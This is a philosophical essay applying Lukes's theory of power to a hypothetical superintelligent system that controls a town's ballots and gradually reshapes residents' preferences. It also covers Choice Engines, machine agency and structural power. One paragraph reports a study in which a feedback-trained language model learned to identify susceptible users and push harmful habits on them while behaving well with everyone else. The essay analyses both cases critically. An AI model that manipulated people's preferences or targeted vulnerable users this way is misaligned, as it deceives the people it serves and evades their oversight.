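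The mathematics cannot show which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep every number in Bob's case and change the story so that the influence looks desirable. The programme in Andhra Pradesh also changed what people wanted, and the women whose wants it changed approved of the result, as Bob does. Preferring the village programme to the conspiracy theories requires knowing something about clean water and about how each change came about. Carroll and colleagues still expect that AI systems can learn to help people acceptably, as humans help one another without having solved this problem.

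### Later proposals

Some researchers have tried to separate good influence from bad. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and they stress that people have preferences about how their own preferences change. A resident might be happy to learn from experience with the machines but object to a series of ballots designed to get her used to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers systems that aim at what people would want if they were better informed or had reflected more. This approach helps where people are learning what they like. The paper raises the question of what should happen if an oppressive or addictive environment has shaped their preferences, and more information may not undo that influence.

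Training on approval can also produce influence that most people never see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them and treated nearly everyone else properly. In the town that would be about 18 people, and a survey of the other residents would find nothing wrong. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the study shows a model winning approval, not permanently changing what people want.

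Kanwal and Tran think trying to keep AI from influencing what people want is hopeless, and propose regulating the influence instead. They argue that if a system is judged only by how well it satisfies preferences, no one can tell from its score whether it respects people or has shaped them into compliance. Their model separates what the AI does from how it presents information and frames options, so that designers and institutions can govern the framing. The system in the town controls its own framing as well as its actions.

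One of Kanwal and Tran's constraints requires that people approve of how things went, judging by the preferences they end up with. If this were the only constraint, the drift to 60 would be allowed, since after ten years the median resident wants 59 and has little to regret. Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including limits on manipulation, and preventing such a drift would depend mostly on those.

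*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) considers not only whether people are satisfied but also whether they have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and help to govern the systems that structure their choices. These conditions would reveal the problem in the town's early years, when 40 was missing from the ballot and only the system could write one. They would be less help if the system handed over the drafting after ten years, since residents could then put any share to a vote and would choose 59.

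## Is it still power if people are better off?

After ten years at 60, the median resident wants 59. So far the example has left open whether the system was right to think 60 best. Suppose it was, and the streets are in good repair, the records are accurate and people have more time for things they enjoy. A defender of the system might say that nobody has power over a town this well served. Lukes's 1974 text supports that defence, but he rejects it in his 2005 text.

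### Influence, authority and the 1974 definition

People affect one another all the time, so Lukes argued in 1974 that a definition of power has to pick out the effects that are significant. He picked the harmful ones, which is why his definition required A to affect B in a manner contrary to B's interests. A diagram in the same chapter sorts the ways of affecting people by whether interests conflict, either observably or latently. Its main divisions look like this:

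| Way of affecting people | Interests conflict | Interests do not conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion, force, manipulation | Power | No entry |
| Influence without threats | Power | Influence only |
| Authority | Power | Authority only |

Suppose residents vote for 60 because the system's briefing convinces them. If 60 is bad for them, there is a latent, unnoticed conflict, and the system has exercised power. If 60 is good for them, the same briefing and vote amount only to influence or authority. An investigator could not tell which it was by watching the system, because the difference lies entirely in the residents' interests.

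Lukes drew this consequence himself when he wrote, against Parsons and Arendt, that if people cooperate and affect one another significantly without a conflict of interests, this is influence, not power. The blank entry in the table is still a problem. If the system hides 40 from residents who have come to want 60 and are better off with it, it seems to be manipulating them, but the diagram has no place for manipulation without a conflict.

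The definition and the diagram also give different results for a system with no interests of its own. The diagram requires a conflict between two sets of interests, so even harm done by such a system would count as mere influence. The definition mentions only B's interests, so it counts harm as power whether or not A gains anything. The definition seems better here, since a poisoner has power over his victims even if he gains nothing by poisoning them.

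### What are the residents' interests?

In Lukes's 1974 account, the answer depends on what the residents' interests are. Saying that a policy is in people's interests already gives a reason for adopting it. The liberal, reformist and radical conceptions of interests behind his three views of power lead to different conclusions about the town.

| Conception | What shows people's interests | First year at 60 | After ten years |
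|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | The policy preferences they express by taking part in politics | They voted for 60 over 20, so 60 serves them | They vote to keep 60 |
| Reformist | Those preferences, and wants that politics deflects or conceals | Most want 40, so leaving it off the ballot harms them | Most want about 60, so the harm has gone |
| Radical | What they would want if they were able to make the choice | Their votes and complaints do not settle it | Their contentment does not settle it |

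The liberal conception is the most favourable to the system, because it relies only on choices that the system has framed. On the reformist conception, the system harms the residents at first and then stops harming them, although all that has changed is that they have got used to 60. Only the radical conception allows that the system may still be harming them after they have adapted, but on that conception nobody can infer their interests from what they say or do.

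In 2005 Lukes called his earlier account of interests perfunctory and criticised it for treating each person's interests as a single thing. He now distinguished between people's preferences, the conditions anyone needs for a decent life (such as health and shelter), and whatever makes a particular life worthwhile. These can conflict, as when some fundamentalist Christians refuse life-saving treatment because they believe accepting it would damn them. In the town, a man who used to mend the streets may enjoy better streets at 60 but miss the work that gave his days a purpose, so there may be no single answer to whether he is better off.

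### If the system is right and the residents disagree

In the first year, most residents want 40 and the system gets 60 approved. If 60 is in their real interests, the case resembles one Lukes considered in 1974, in which A and B want different things but what A wants is in B's real interests. He saw two ways to describe it.

On one description, A has power over B only until B recognises his real interests, so Lukes calls the power relation "self-annihilating". On the other, B has a real interest in his own autonomy, so controlling him against his objections cannot be in his real interests, however much it benefits him in other ways.

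Lukes saw that the view that A's power over B ends once B recognizes their real interests could give tyrants an excuse, because any ruler can claim that the subjects will be grateful later. The appeal to autonomy blocks that excuse but counts most or all influence as power. Lukes was attracted to it but inclined towards the first view, and he added a safeguard. B, not A, must decide what B's real interests are, choosing with relative autonomy and independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation.

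By either description, the system has power over the residents in the first year. Ten years later, the appeal to autonomy no longer clearly applies, because Lukes worded it to cover control that B "objects or resists", and nobody objects any more. The residents also seem to have recognised that 60 is good for them, but they did so while the system was keeping 40 off the ballot, so their recognition does not meet Lukes's condition. He suggests they might meet it through democratic participation, but that is little help in a town where the system writes every proposal.

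### Power that does people good

By 2005 Lukes thought his 1974 definition of power was mistaken because it described domination, which is only one kind of power. Other kinds can serve the interests of the people subject to them.

Lukes took several examples from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A law that makes people wear seat belts limits their freedom to protect them. Teachers, therapists and mothers can use their power to make other people more capable, and Socrates confused young Athenians to help them know themselves. Lukes added orchestra conductors, sports coaches and army officers, whose commands make a shared activity possible. He also cited the sociologist Richard Sennett, who argues that depending on others can be dignified.

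On Lukes's account, the good the system does is evidence of its power. He compares people's power partly by how deeply they can affect others' interests, for better or worse, so a judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who cannot. Likewise, a system that has transformed the town's streets and everyone's working day has more power over the residents than one whose work made little difference. Lukes admits that the concept gives no rule for weighing the ability to help against the ability to harm.

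The defender can still argue that the system does not dominate anyone. Lukes uses "domination" for power that works against the interests of the people subject to it, whereas for Pettit an uncontrolled ability to interfere is enough. But Lukes also describes domination, in Spinoza's terms, as preventing people from living as their "own nature and judgment dictate". If the system improved the town residents' health and leisure while weakening their judgement, it could dominate them in Spinoza's sense without working against their interests, unless being able to judge for oneself is one of those interests.

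The 2005 text seems right about power. A father who holds his daughter's hand at the kerb has power over her, and it would be odd to say that he loses it because he is keeping her safe. The change also matters in practice, because under the 1974 definition, showing that the system is benevolent would show that it has no power to control, while under the later one the residents would still have good reason to ask what limits its power.

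### Could the residents confirm that it is benevolent?

Lukes requires B to judge independently of A's power. This condition is hard to meet in the town, because the residents would have to judge the system using information, channels and options that it supplies. If all their judgements depend on its power, they cannot use Lukes's method to prove either that the system is benevolent, though it might be, or that it is harming them.

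Early critics saw problems with the condition even for human rulers. Lukes quotes Ted Benton, who asked how anyone would know that A had withdrawn enough power, or that some third party was not influencing B instead. Benton added that if we imagine people raised under radically different institutions, it is unclear whether they are still the same people. Another critic, Bradshaw, thought that removing one influence after another led towards "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena". Without the system, the town would have no ballots, no briefings and perhaps no street repairs, so what people would want there may be poor evidence of what is good for them with the system in place.

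One reply is that people do not need complete independence. Lukes asked only for relative autonomy, and in 2005 he stressed that power over beliefs and desires is confined to particular areas of life and is never fully effective outside fiction. He cites Nussbaum's account of women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped valuing traditions of deference they had once thought good. He finds this evidence compelling, provided one can show that no other source was pressuring the women.

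The residents, too, can judge some things for themselves, such as whether their streets flood. But to judge whether 60 is better than 40, they would have to know what life is like at 40, and they would learn most of that through the system. Lukes's confidence that such power is only ever partly effective also rests on experience with human rulers. The residents' partial independence could therefore confirm that particular services are good, but it gives less support to a judgment about the whole arrangement.

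Another reply is to use a standard that does not depend on what the residents think. In 2005 Lukes noted that damage to people's health is against their interests even if they actively seek it. The philosopher Gilabert defends a broader account in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, in which some things are good for people because they have reason to want them, whether or not they do. He uses this account to criticise work under capitalism, which he thinks stunts people's ability to direct themselves and develop their talents. He says one of the stories that keep workers content with this is that work is only a means to an income and they should look for well-being elsewhere.

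Gilabert's account could give a reason to object to the system even in a town that is happy with it. If street repair or record-keeping used to let some residents develop a skill and make decisions together, they may have lost something good without missing it. They may also have been glad to escape dull work, and anyone applying his account would have to weigh that too.

Objective standards are probably the best way around the problem of independence, because outsiders can check whether residents are ill more easily than they can find out what residents would want in a different world. But the machines keep the town's records, so somebody would need figures from another source. Even with good figures, a list of basic goods might show that nobody in town was deprived without showing whether 40 or 60 was better.

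The residents might also live at 60 first and then judge whether it was worth it, as people often come to accept what a strict teacher did for them. But Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, who approves of the conspiracy theories once he believes them, shows that approval may itself be a product of the influence. Telling the residents how they adapted may not be enough to correct this. Gilabert, following Marx, warns that people may remain prone to an illusion even after they understand it, for as long as they live in the conditions that produce it. A better judge would be someone who had lived for years at both 40 and 60, with the years at 40 spent outside the system's reach, but no such person exists if the system runs every town.

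### Who names people's real interests?

Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby had objected to the idea of real interests before Lukes wrote about them. He argued that if analysts may assign interests to a class, they can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever those members disagree. Bradshaw complained that Lukes used a Marxist notion without Marxism, which at least offers a theory of where a class's interests lie. Benton argued that asking what B would choose under better conditions still leaves the decision to an outside observer, who has to judge which conditions count and what B would choose in them.

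Other critics considered the idea condescending. The political scientist Colin Hay wrote that it treats ordinary people as dupes and assumes that academics can see through what deceives them. Social Theory Applied quotes David West's charge that Lukes keeps the standpoint people use to justify paternalistic interventions.

In his 2005 reply, Lukes accepted that anyone who says power has shaped people's beliefs against their interests is judging those beliefs from outside. But he denied that this is a claim to special access to the truth. By "false consciousness" he meant the effect of a power to mislead, for instance through censorship or by discouraging people from using adult judgement. He also gave up on a definitive list of real interests. Which interests count as real depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, and the researcher has to justify the choice. For example, steelworkers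 in Gary who had to choose between clean air and their jobs might have had a real interest in national pollution controls that would let them have both.

This reply works fairly well for a sociologist, who can be wrong about the steelworkers but can't do anything to them. It works less well for the system, which can act on its conclusions without first persuading anyone that it is right. If it concludes that the residents really need 60, it can write the next ballot accordingly. It is then both A and the observer who says what is good for B. Lukes's 1974 condition forbids A to settle B's interests in this way, but includes no way for B to stop it.

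West proposed a definition that avoids naming real interests. On his account, A has power over B when A intrudes on the process by which B forms his own interests. The benefits of 60 would then be irrelevant, and the residents would only need to know whether they had come to want 60 through a process of their own.

It is hard to say which influences intrude. Lukes cites the philosopher Charles Taylor's observation that people usually come to like the food they ate as children, which hardly means that their culture dominates them. West's definition gives sensible results in at least two versions of the town. The system intrudes if it keeps 40 off the ballot so that residents will get used to 60, but not if residents choose 60 in a fair vote between all the shares and then get used to it, even though they end up wanting the same thing in both cases.

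### Is it power to give people good reasons?

Suppose the system gives up control of the agenda. It puts both 40 and 60 on the ballot and writes an honest briefing that leads a majority to change their minds and vote for 60. In 1974, Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion of this kind is a form of power.

Lukes was unsure whether rational persuasion is a form of power. He was inclined to say yes because A causes B to think or do something B otherwise would not have. He was also inclined to say no because B freely accepts A's reasons, so the reasons, or B's acceptance of them, seem responsible for the change. He suspected a basic conflict between seeing people's thoughts as effects of causes and seeing them as responses to reasons, and he saw no way to resolve it.

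One can still tell some cases apart by asking what would have happened if the system had preferred 40. If it could have written an equally honest briefing from other true facts, and the residents would then have voted for 40, the system's preference explains the result better than the residents' reasoning does. If any fair selection of facts would have led them to 60, their reasoning explains it. A superintelligence that knew which facts would persuade which residents could often produce the first kind of result without including a false or irrelevant sentence.

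### Sunstein's Choice Engines

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, has made the best-known recent case for machines that steer people's choices for their own good. His *Liberal AI* (2026) describes "Choice Engines", AI tools that help people choose. They could supply information that people lack and correct for biases that lead people to harm their future selves (he calls these harms "internalities"). Because people care about different things, the engines would adapt to each person and leave everyone a lot of freedom to choose.

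*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) sorts the debate into three camps. Coercive paternalists think that the evidence of human error greatly strengthens the case for bans and mandates. Libertarian paternalists use the same evidence to support "nudges" such as reminders and automatic enrolment, which leave people free to choose otherwise. Antipaternalists reject both conclusions. Choice Engines extend the libertarian approach, but in *Brave New World?* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, Sunstein allowed that they might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of costs to other people. A requirement would go further than the system does, since it could block a choice.

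Sunstein bases his defense of freedom of choice on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that individuals usually know their own situation better than officials do. He also warns that self-interested or badly informed people might use choice engines to exploit biases, and that the engines might deceive or manipulate their users. He calls for legal safeguards against both.

An engine that worked as he hopes would exercise influence by the 1974 definition, since it serves its users' interests. The 2005 text is harder to apply, because power there constrains choices and a nudge removes no options. But in the 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, Lukes counts nudging as one way the social power of some people over others operates. He asks whether this form of power is beneficent or inherently manipulative, but doesn't decide.

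In *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to Sunstein, Brendan McCord accepts that Choice Engines might do everything Sunstein promises and argues that this is what makes them dangerous. He points out that Mill also valued choosing as exercise and, in *On Liberty*, compared mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. A woman who lets an engine choose her car may get a better one. If she lets it make every important decision for ten years, McCord thinks, she will still be free to refuse its advice but no longer able to judge when she should.

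He also asks who decides what counts as a bias. Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of biases. To do this, an engine must determine, for example, whether a man who spends his savings on a holiday lacks self-control or simply values the present. As the man follows the engine's advice, his wants move towards its model of him, and the advice looks better and better. McCord calls this "constitutional drift". It closely resembles the residents' drift towards 60, except that the standard for judging people's choices also moves.

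McCord's evidence for the loss of judgement is weaker. He cites a study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work but 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. This shows that people can do better work with help and learn less from it, but not that adults who take advice about cars or insurance lose the ability to decide what matters to them. People have long relied on doctors and accountants, and many would be happy to get less practice at comparing insurance policies. McCord's point about who defines a bias does not depend on this evidence, and it is the more serious problem for Sunstein, because safeguards against deception would not catch an engine that honestly applied its own idea of a sensible person.

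McCord ends with Alexis de Tocqueville, who imagined a mild and far-sighted power that looks after people's pleasures. Tocqueville wrote that it would resemble a parent's power if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in childhood. The comparison helps distinguish Wartenberg's teachers from a machine that only makes good choices for its users. The 2025 preface mentions research in which teaching people simple skills, such as how to understand risks, can work better than nudging them. A Choice Engine could teach by showing a user how to compare two loans and then letting her compare them. This would answer much of McCord's objection, but it would put some burden on users who only wanted the cheaper loan.

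## Can a machine that has to set some conditions be said to exercise power?

If a machine is the wrong kind of thing to have power, Sunstein's Choice Engines and the town's system may steer people without having power over them. Lukes suggests this in the 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, where he says that we attribute social and political power to agents, whether individuals or groups, not to impersonal forces or "to machines or algorithms". He adds that we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests, so we are interested in the power of humans.

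Lukes declines to predict how AI will affect power, except to say that it favours people with the expertise to use it. But he relies on an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, like printing or libraries, and reorganise information that people have produced. Unlike intelligent agents, they argue, large models cannot tell truth from falsehood, revise their picture of the world when new evidence arrives, or form new goals and act on them, however big they get. Lukes adds that the models lack independent judgement, by which he means the ability to stand back and tell what is moral from what is merely customary.

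This description does not fit the system, whether or not it is fair to the AI of late 2026. The system forms its own view of the best share, predicts how residents will vote and drafts accordingly. Lukes gives no reason why a machine with these capacities could not be an agent. He says more about what an agent needs in his older texts.

### Could it have done otherwise?

In 1974 Lukes argued that saying someone exercised power assumes that they could have acted differently, and that they either knew the consequences or could have found them out. In 2005 he added Anthony Kenny's idea of "two-way powers", abilities that an agent can choose whether to use. Understanding a language is not a two-way power, because someone who knows English cannot choose not to understand an English sentence they overhear.

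Writing a ballot is a two-way power. The system could have proposed 40, and it knew what would follow from either 40 or 60. A tired human clerk who drafted the same ballot might say in her defense that she had copied last year's wording without thinking, but the system has no such excuse.

Lukes had in mind a contrast between agents who have some room to choose and agents whose circumstances leave them none. A program doesn't fall into the second group merely because its code and inputs determine what it does. If being unable to do otherwise in that sense ruled out power, it would rule out human power too, assuming human brains also obey physical laws. A practical test is whether the drafting responds to reasons. For example, the system might draft a different ballot if it received evidence that many residents missed the work they used to do, whereas a program that only reprints last year's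 ballot would not.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, proposes a similar test for machines. If A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent, then A very likely has power over B. He stresses that the agency this test requires is different from moral agency and does not require consciousness. A machine that applies rules people have written is their tool, but a machine may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that nobody can control.

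| | Could it have done otherwise? | Could it have foreseen the result? | Free of another's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that reprints last year's ballot | No | No | No |
| A clerk who drafts what the mayor tells her to | Yes, but she might lose her job | Partly | No |
| Hundreds of households, each deciding whether to hire machines | Each could, but none could change the total | Hardly | Yes |
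| The system | Yes | Yes, better than anyone in town | Yes, unless its designers can steer it |

The superintelligence is a clearer case of a machine with power over people than chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though Lazar considers these "pretty clear cases" too. His judgment seems too quick by his own test, since the companies that run the chatbots can retrain or withdraw them. He also says that OpenAI, by restricting its models, uses them to govern users, which makes the power sound like OpenAI's.

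Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) use a less demanding test in *The Digital Gorilla*, which proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. They point out that the law came to treat corporations as actors because others were already negotiating with and regulating them, without anyone having to believe that a corporation had a soul. On their criterion, something functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Markets and cultures don't qualify because they have no clear boundaries and produce no decisions that anyone can trace back to them.

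The system qualifies because residents can reject its proposals but cannot get a proposal from anyone else. However, a traffic light seems to qualify as well. Drivers organise their behaviour around it and cannot override it, yet the road authority holds the power over them. The criterion covers people's dependence on a machine but not whether the machine could have done otherwise. It may be good enough for deciding what to regulate, but Lazar's test is better for deciding who has power.

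Bahrami (2025) thinks that today's specialised AI is "not an agent in itself" but has an "agential quality", partly because of how people use it and partly because its algorithms are somewhat autonomous. That is reasonable for a program that ranks job applicants, but it understates what the superintelligence can do.

### Does power require a conscience?

Lukes's remaining point is about independent moral judgement. If the system follows a rule that settled questions do not return to the ballot, and cannot judge whether the rule is fair, blaming it makes little sense. But it could still have power, just as a king who could not tell moral wrongs from breaches of etiquette would still have power over his subjects.

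Lukes himself gives a reason to keep blame and power apart. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), a debate about whether power always belongs to someone, he takes up the philosopher Peter Morriss's question of what we need the concept of power for. Morriss found three uses. We want to know who can do what, as the CIA does when it decides whom to bribe. We want to know whom to hold responsible. And we want to judge how far a society leaves its members free from other people's power and able to meet their own needs.

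The system's lack of moral judgement affects only the question of responsibility, and only part of that. A resident who wants 40 on the ballot still needs to know who could put it there, and the system could. Someone comparing the town with its neighbours would also have to take the system into account. Lukes distinguishes moral responsibility, which involves praise and blame, from political responsibility, which involves calling someone to account and can include demanding that they fix a problem they did not cause. Residents could demand reasons and a remedy from the system even if they could not sensibly blame it.

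Lukes would probably reply that holding the powerful to account means more than this. People can vote out, prosecute or shame a mayor, but these sanctions may do nothing to a machine. He would be right, but this would be a strange reason to think the residents are free of its power, since an official whom nobody could punish or shame would worry them more than an ordinary one.

### Does the power belong to the designers?

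Somebody gave the system its goals, chose the data it learned from and decided to install it in the town. The power may belong to those people, depending on what they can still do.

If the designers told the system to aim for 60 and could change the target to 30 overnight, the power is mostly theirs, and the system is like the clerk who drafts what the mayor tells her to. If they told it only to serve the town well, and it arrived at 60 by reasoning they can't follow or correct, the system holds the power under Lazar's test.

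Suppose instead that people can switch the machine off but not steer it. They are then like a parliament that can dismiss a government but cannot write its bills, and both the people and the machine would have power. Lazar's condition about control therefore works better as a matter of degree. A benefits officer still has a good deal of power over applicants if the minister who can reverse the officer's decisions never reads the files.

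Designers who have lost control of the system may still be responsible for installing it, just as Lukes's drug company is responsible for dangers it could have discovered. Even if they cannot predict what their machine will aim at, they can know that they cannot predict it. But being responsible for that past decision does not let them change this year's ballot.

Lukes ties power to agents partly so that the powerful cannot escape responsibility by "blaming the system", meaning the structure of society. His example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, explained the slow federal response by saying that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. But a Michigan sheriff, Warren Evans, ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests and sent help. In the town, the council and the designers could blame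 the system and mean the machine. This would be an evasion if they could have changed the ballot, but true if they could not. In that case, insisting that only humans have power would hide the machine's role.

### Something has to go on the ballot

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that influencing people's choices is often unavoidable. A school cafeteria has to set out the food in some order, and the order affects what children take. The manager can choose the order for the children's health, for profit or at random. Thaler and Sunstein use this example to answer people who object to any steering of choices. A defender of the system could use the same reasoning to argue that it exercises no power when it sets a ballot's wording, its date and what happens if the residents vote no. Every ballot needs these things, so the system cannot avoid setting them.

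It is mostly true that the system has to set some conditions, but it may still exercise power by choosing which ones. It has to propose some figure, but nothing forces it to propose 60. A cafeteria manager who puts sweets at the front because a supplier has bribed her can't excuse herself by saying that something had to go there.

In the town, one can calculate how much choice of direction the system has when the median resident wants 40 and only the system can make proposals.

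| Fallback | Lowest share the system can bring about | Highest share it can bring about | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 35 | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The system has to draft a proposal in every row, but its draft can move the result by 80 points in the top row and has no effect in the bottom row. Having to write the ballot is therefore different from having power over the result. If residents could freely amend the proposal, they would end up at 40 whatever the fallback, and the difference would be zero in every row, even though somebody would still have to write a first draft.

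In the votes on tax cuts, a clinic and a library, the order settles the result. This is still true if the town draws the order by lot, but then nobody has chosen which option wins.

Some effects are unavoidable. Residents may stop learning to keep records simply because a machine exists that keeps them perfectly. If the system could not prevent this, then on Lukes's criteria causing it is not an exercise of power.

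Anyone who says the system only passes on constraints it did not choose is treating it much as some Marxists treated rulers. Nicos Poulantzas described people as "bearers" of objective social structures. His fellow Marxist Ralph Miliband objected that this reduced those who run the state to functionaries. Lukes discussed the dispute in 1974 and concluded that power would have no place in a society where structures determined everything. He argued that agents act within limits that usually leave them some choice. With the fallback at 20, the system's limits leave it a range of 40 points to choose from.

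### Fate and power

Lukes found support in C. Wright Mills, who distinguished power from fate. For Mills, events are fate when they are beyond the control of any group that is compact enough to identify, powerful enough to make consequential decisions, and able to foresee the results. If the machines' share rose from 20 to 60 because hundreds of households and businesses each hired a few machines, that would be fate, but the same rise is an exercise of power if one system writes every proposal and can forecast every vote.

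With a superintelligence, many outcomes once attributed to fate would therefore count as exercises of power, because the more it could foresee and change, the less often it could claim that something was unavoidable. At the extreme this becomes absurd, since a system that could prevent almost anything would be exercising power over every quarrel and broken fence it didn't prevent.

In 2005 Lukes proposed that a failure to act counts as an exercise of power only when the agent was expected to act, could have done so, and could be held responsible for not doing so. The residents rely on the system to write ballots, so leaving 40 off is an exercise of power. Staying out of their marriages isn't, because they don't expect the system to settle those. If it were able to interfere in their marriages, it would still have power over them, but as a capacity it doesn't use.

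### Whose decision is it?

Residents might also say that nobody has power over their votes because the votes are their own. Nesov defends a strong version of this view in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*. He argues that people decide what to do even though everything they do obeys the laws of physics. If a superintelligence arranged the world as thoroughly as physics does, you would still be the reason for your decisions. It might even show you a proof of what you were about to do, but you could ignore it and do something else, which would make the proof wrong.

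Readers replied that a superintelligence would not need to make people's decisions if it controlled the circumstances in which they made them. One compared this to boiling a kettle, where you control whether the water boils without directing each exchange of heat inside it. Another accepted that people would still be the proximate cause of their actions, but said they would no longer be the ultimate cause if the control never failed. Nesov answered that if manipulation is strong enough to override you, you are no longer there to decide anything.

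When the median resident votes for 55 over 20, she makes the decision for her own reason, but the system chose the two options. Dahl's policeman likewise has power over drivers without turning their steering wheels. Nesov's argument shows that the resident made the decision, but it doesn't settle who had power over the result, so both sides can be right about the ballot.

The comparison with physics also leaves out what makes the system powerful. Unlike gravity, the system selects one arrangement from many because of how people will respond to it.

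Nesov's answer about manipulation is less convincing for gradual changes. After ten years the median resident wants 59, and it would be odd to say that the woman who wanted 40 no longer exists. One reader raised the case of people who obey a cult leader in everything. They can still change their minds and leave, even though they may seem absent. Nesov acknowledges that he needs an account of which influences leave a person intact, but he only sketches one.

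### Power without a holder

The French philosopher Michel Foucault would have thought it a mistake to look for the holder of the power at all. As Lukes explained in 2005, Foucault thought that power works through institutions, techniques and everyday habits rather than belonging to particular people or classes, and that it shapes people as well as restraining them. Norms of health or sanity, for instance, produce people who watch and correct themselves. Foucault's best-known illustration was the Panopticon, a prison design meant to control inmates, no matter who is on duty, by making them always aware that someone may be watching.

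On this view, the kind of resident the system produces matters far more than whether the system is an agent. It might produce someone who thinks that taking part in politics means reading a briefing and picking one of two figures, even if nobody intended that. In his later work, Foucault wrote that power is "exercised only over free subjects", which fits a system that works entirely through people's choices.

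Lukes thinks Foucault overstated a familiar point. Everyone acquires roles and habits from the society they grow up in, so if this is always power, the concept does not distinguish a dominated town from any other. Foucault himself eventually reserved "domination" for relations that are permanently one-sided and leave very little liberty. By that standard, one would have to ask whether the residents could ever change who writes the ballots, which is much the same question Lukes would ask.

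### A fourth face?

Lukes notes that the theorist Peter Digeser credited Foucault with revealing a fourth dimension of power. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) describe a different fourth face, "pre-emptive power", which works by predicting what is likely to happen and acting before anyone makes a visible decision. They locate it in combinations of data, models, people and rules, not in the technology alone. For example, a hospital might use forecasts to decide which patients doctors see first, or a trading firm might move its money before other traders react.

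In the town, the system might predict that machine breakdowns in March will start a campaign for 40. If it repairs the machines in February, the campaign never begins. Nobody has a grievance, nothing is missing from the ballot, and the residents' wants have not changed. This looks more like good maintenance than power. If the system instead prevented the campaign by giving its likely organiser a demanding new job, it would be exercising power in the second dimension, by keeping an issue from arising.

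Prediction reverses Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, since the powerful party anticipates what the weaker ones will do. That is an important change in how power works, but it doesn't seem to require a fourth face of power. Tumin and Edelmann offer their paper as a framework for discussion and do not test it against cases that the three dimensions fail to explain.

### If there is nobody to blame

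Clarissa Hayward makes a stronger case for power that nobody holds. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she argues that Lukes leaves out many serious and unequal limits on people's freedom by separating power sharply from structural constraint. In the later dialogue, she and Lukes discuss housing in American cities. Lukes attributes power to landlords who discriminate and to officials who could help but do not. Hayward points out that white families who moved to the suburbs for lower taxes and better services also left poorer Black residents with fewer options, though few of these families intended to. She wants people who study power to examine any social constraint that is significant, unequal and "remediable", meaning that people could change it.

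Her history of federal mortgages shows how an act of power can become a structure. From the 1930s the US government insured loans for white families on condition that they bought homes in segregated areas. Less than 2 per cent of the mortgages it insured up to the early 1960s went to African Americans. The government later stopped discriminating in the loans it insured, but by then white homeowners had an interest in protecting the value of their houses, and the inequality continued. Similarly, people in the town who have sold their tools and trained for other jobs would have reasons to keep the share at 60 even if the system stopped drafting ballots.

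Lukes replies in the dialogue that people can study and fight such constraints without calling them power. He holds that those who could remedy the constraints but do not are powerful, even if they did not cause them. This reply works as long as somebody can remedy the constraints. But suppose that no council, company or group of residents could any longer change how the town's ballots are written. The residents would then have less say over their lives than before, yet on Lukes's 2025 view no human would have this power over them, and the machine could not have it either.

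His 1974 criteria avoid this result because they allow the system to count as an agent. Hayward's approach avoids it too, although her requirement that a constraint be unequal might not be met if the system limited every resident equally. The standard in her 2006 article covers that case because it depends on how much people can help reshape the power relations that affect them. Under that standard, the residents' equality with one another would not make up for their inability to change who writes the ballots.

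## How could anyone tell that people's wants had been shaped?

Anyone can read the town's rules to find out whether residents can change who writes their ballots. It is much harder to find out whether the ballots have changed what residents want, because contented people look much the same whether or not somebody has shaped their wants. In 1974 Lukes set out what someone has to prove when they claim that people's wants have been shaped.

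Showing that power shaped people's wants takes two steps. The first is to establish what people would have done without that power, where Lukes used "do" broadly enough to cover thinking, wanting and feeling. The second is to identify the mechanism by which the powerful kept them from doing it. In the town, where the median resident wants 59 after ten years at 60, a critic would need evidence that residents would have wanted something else without the system. She would also have to explain how the system changed their wants, for instance by keeping 40 off the ballot until they got used to 60.

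These requirements help explain why Dahl and his allies insisted on studying power through open conflict. If one group campaigns for a measure and another defeats it, a researcher knows what the losers would have done had they won. Lukes wrote that conflict provides this counterfactual "ready-made". Without open conflict, the researcher has to find other grounds for saying what people would have done, which Lukes thought difficult but possible.

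### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose a company selling machines runs a campaign in the town, and the campaign alone would have persuaded the residents to want 60. The table gives invented figures for what the median resident wants after ten years.

| | With the campaign | Without the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| With the system | 59 | 59 |
| Without the system | 59 | 40 |

Where there is no campaign, the system makes a difference of 19 points, which Lukes calls an effective exercise of power. Where there is a campaign, removing the system changes nothing, although its ballots would have been enough by themselves. Lukes calls this an operative exercise of power, and he thought it pointless to ask which of the two causes had produced the result, since both had.

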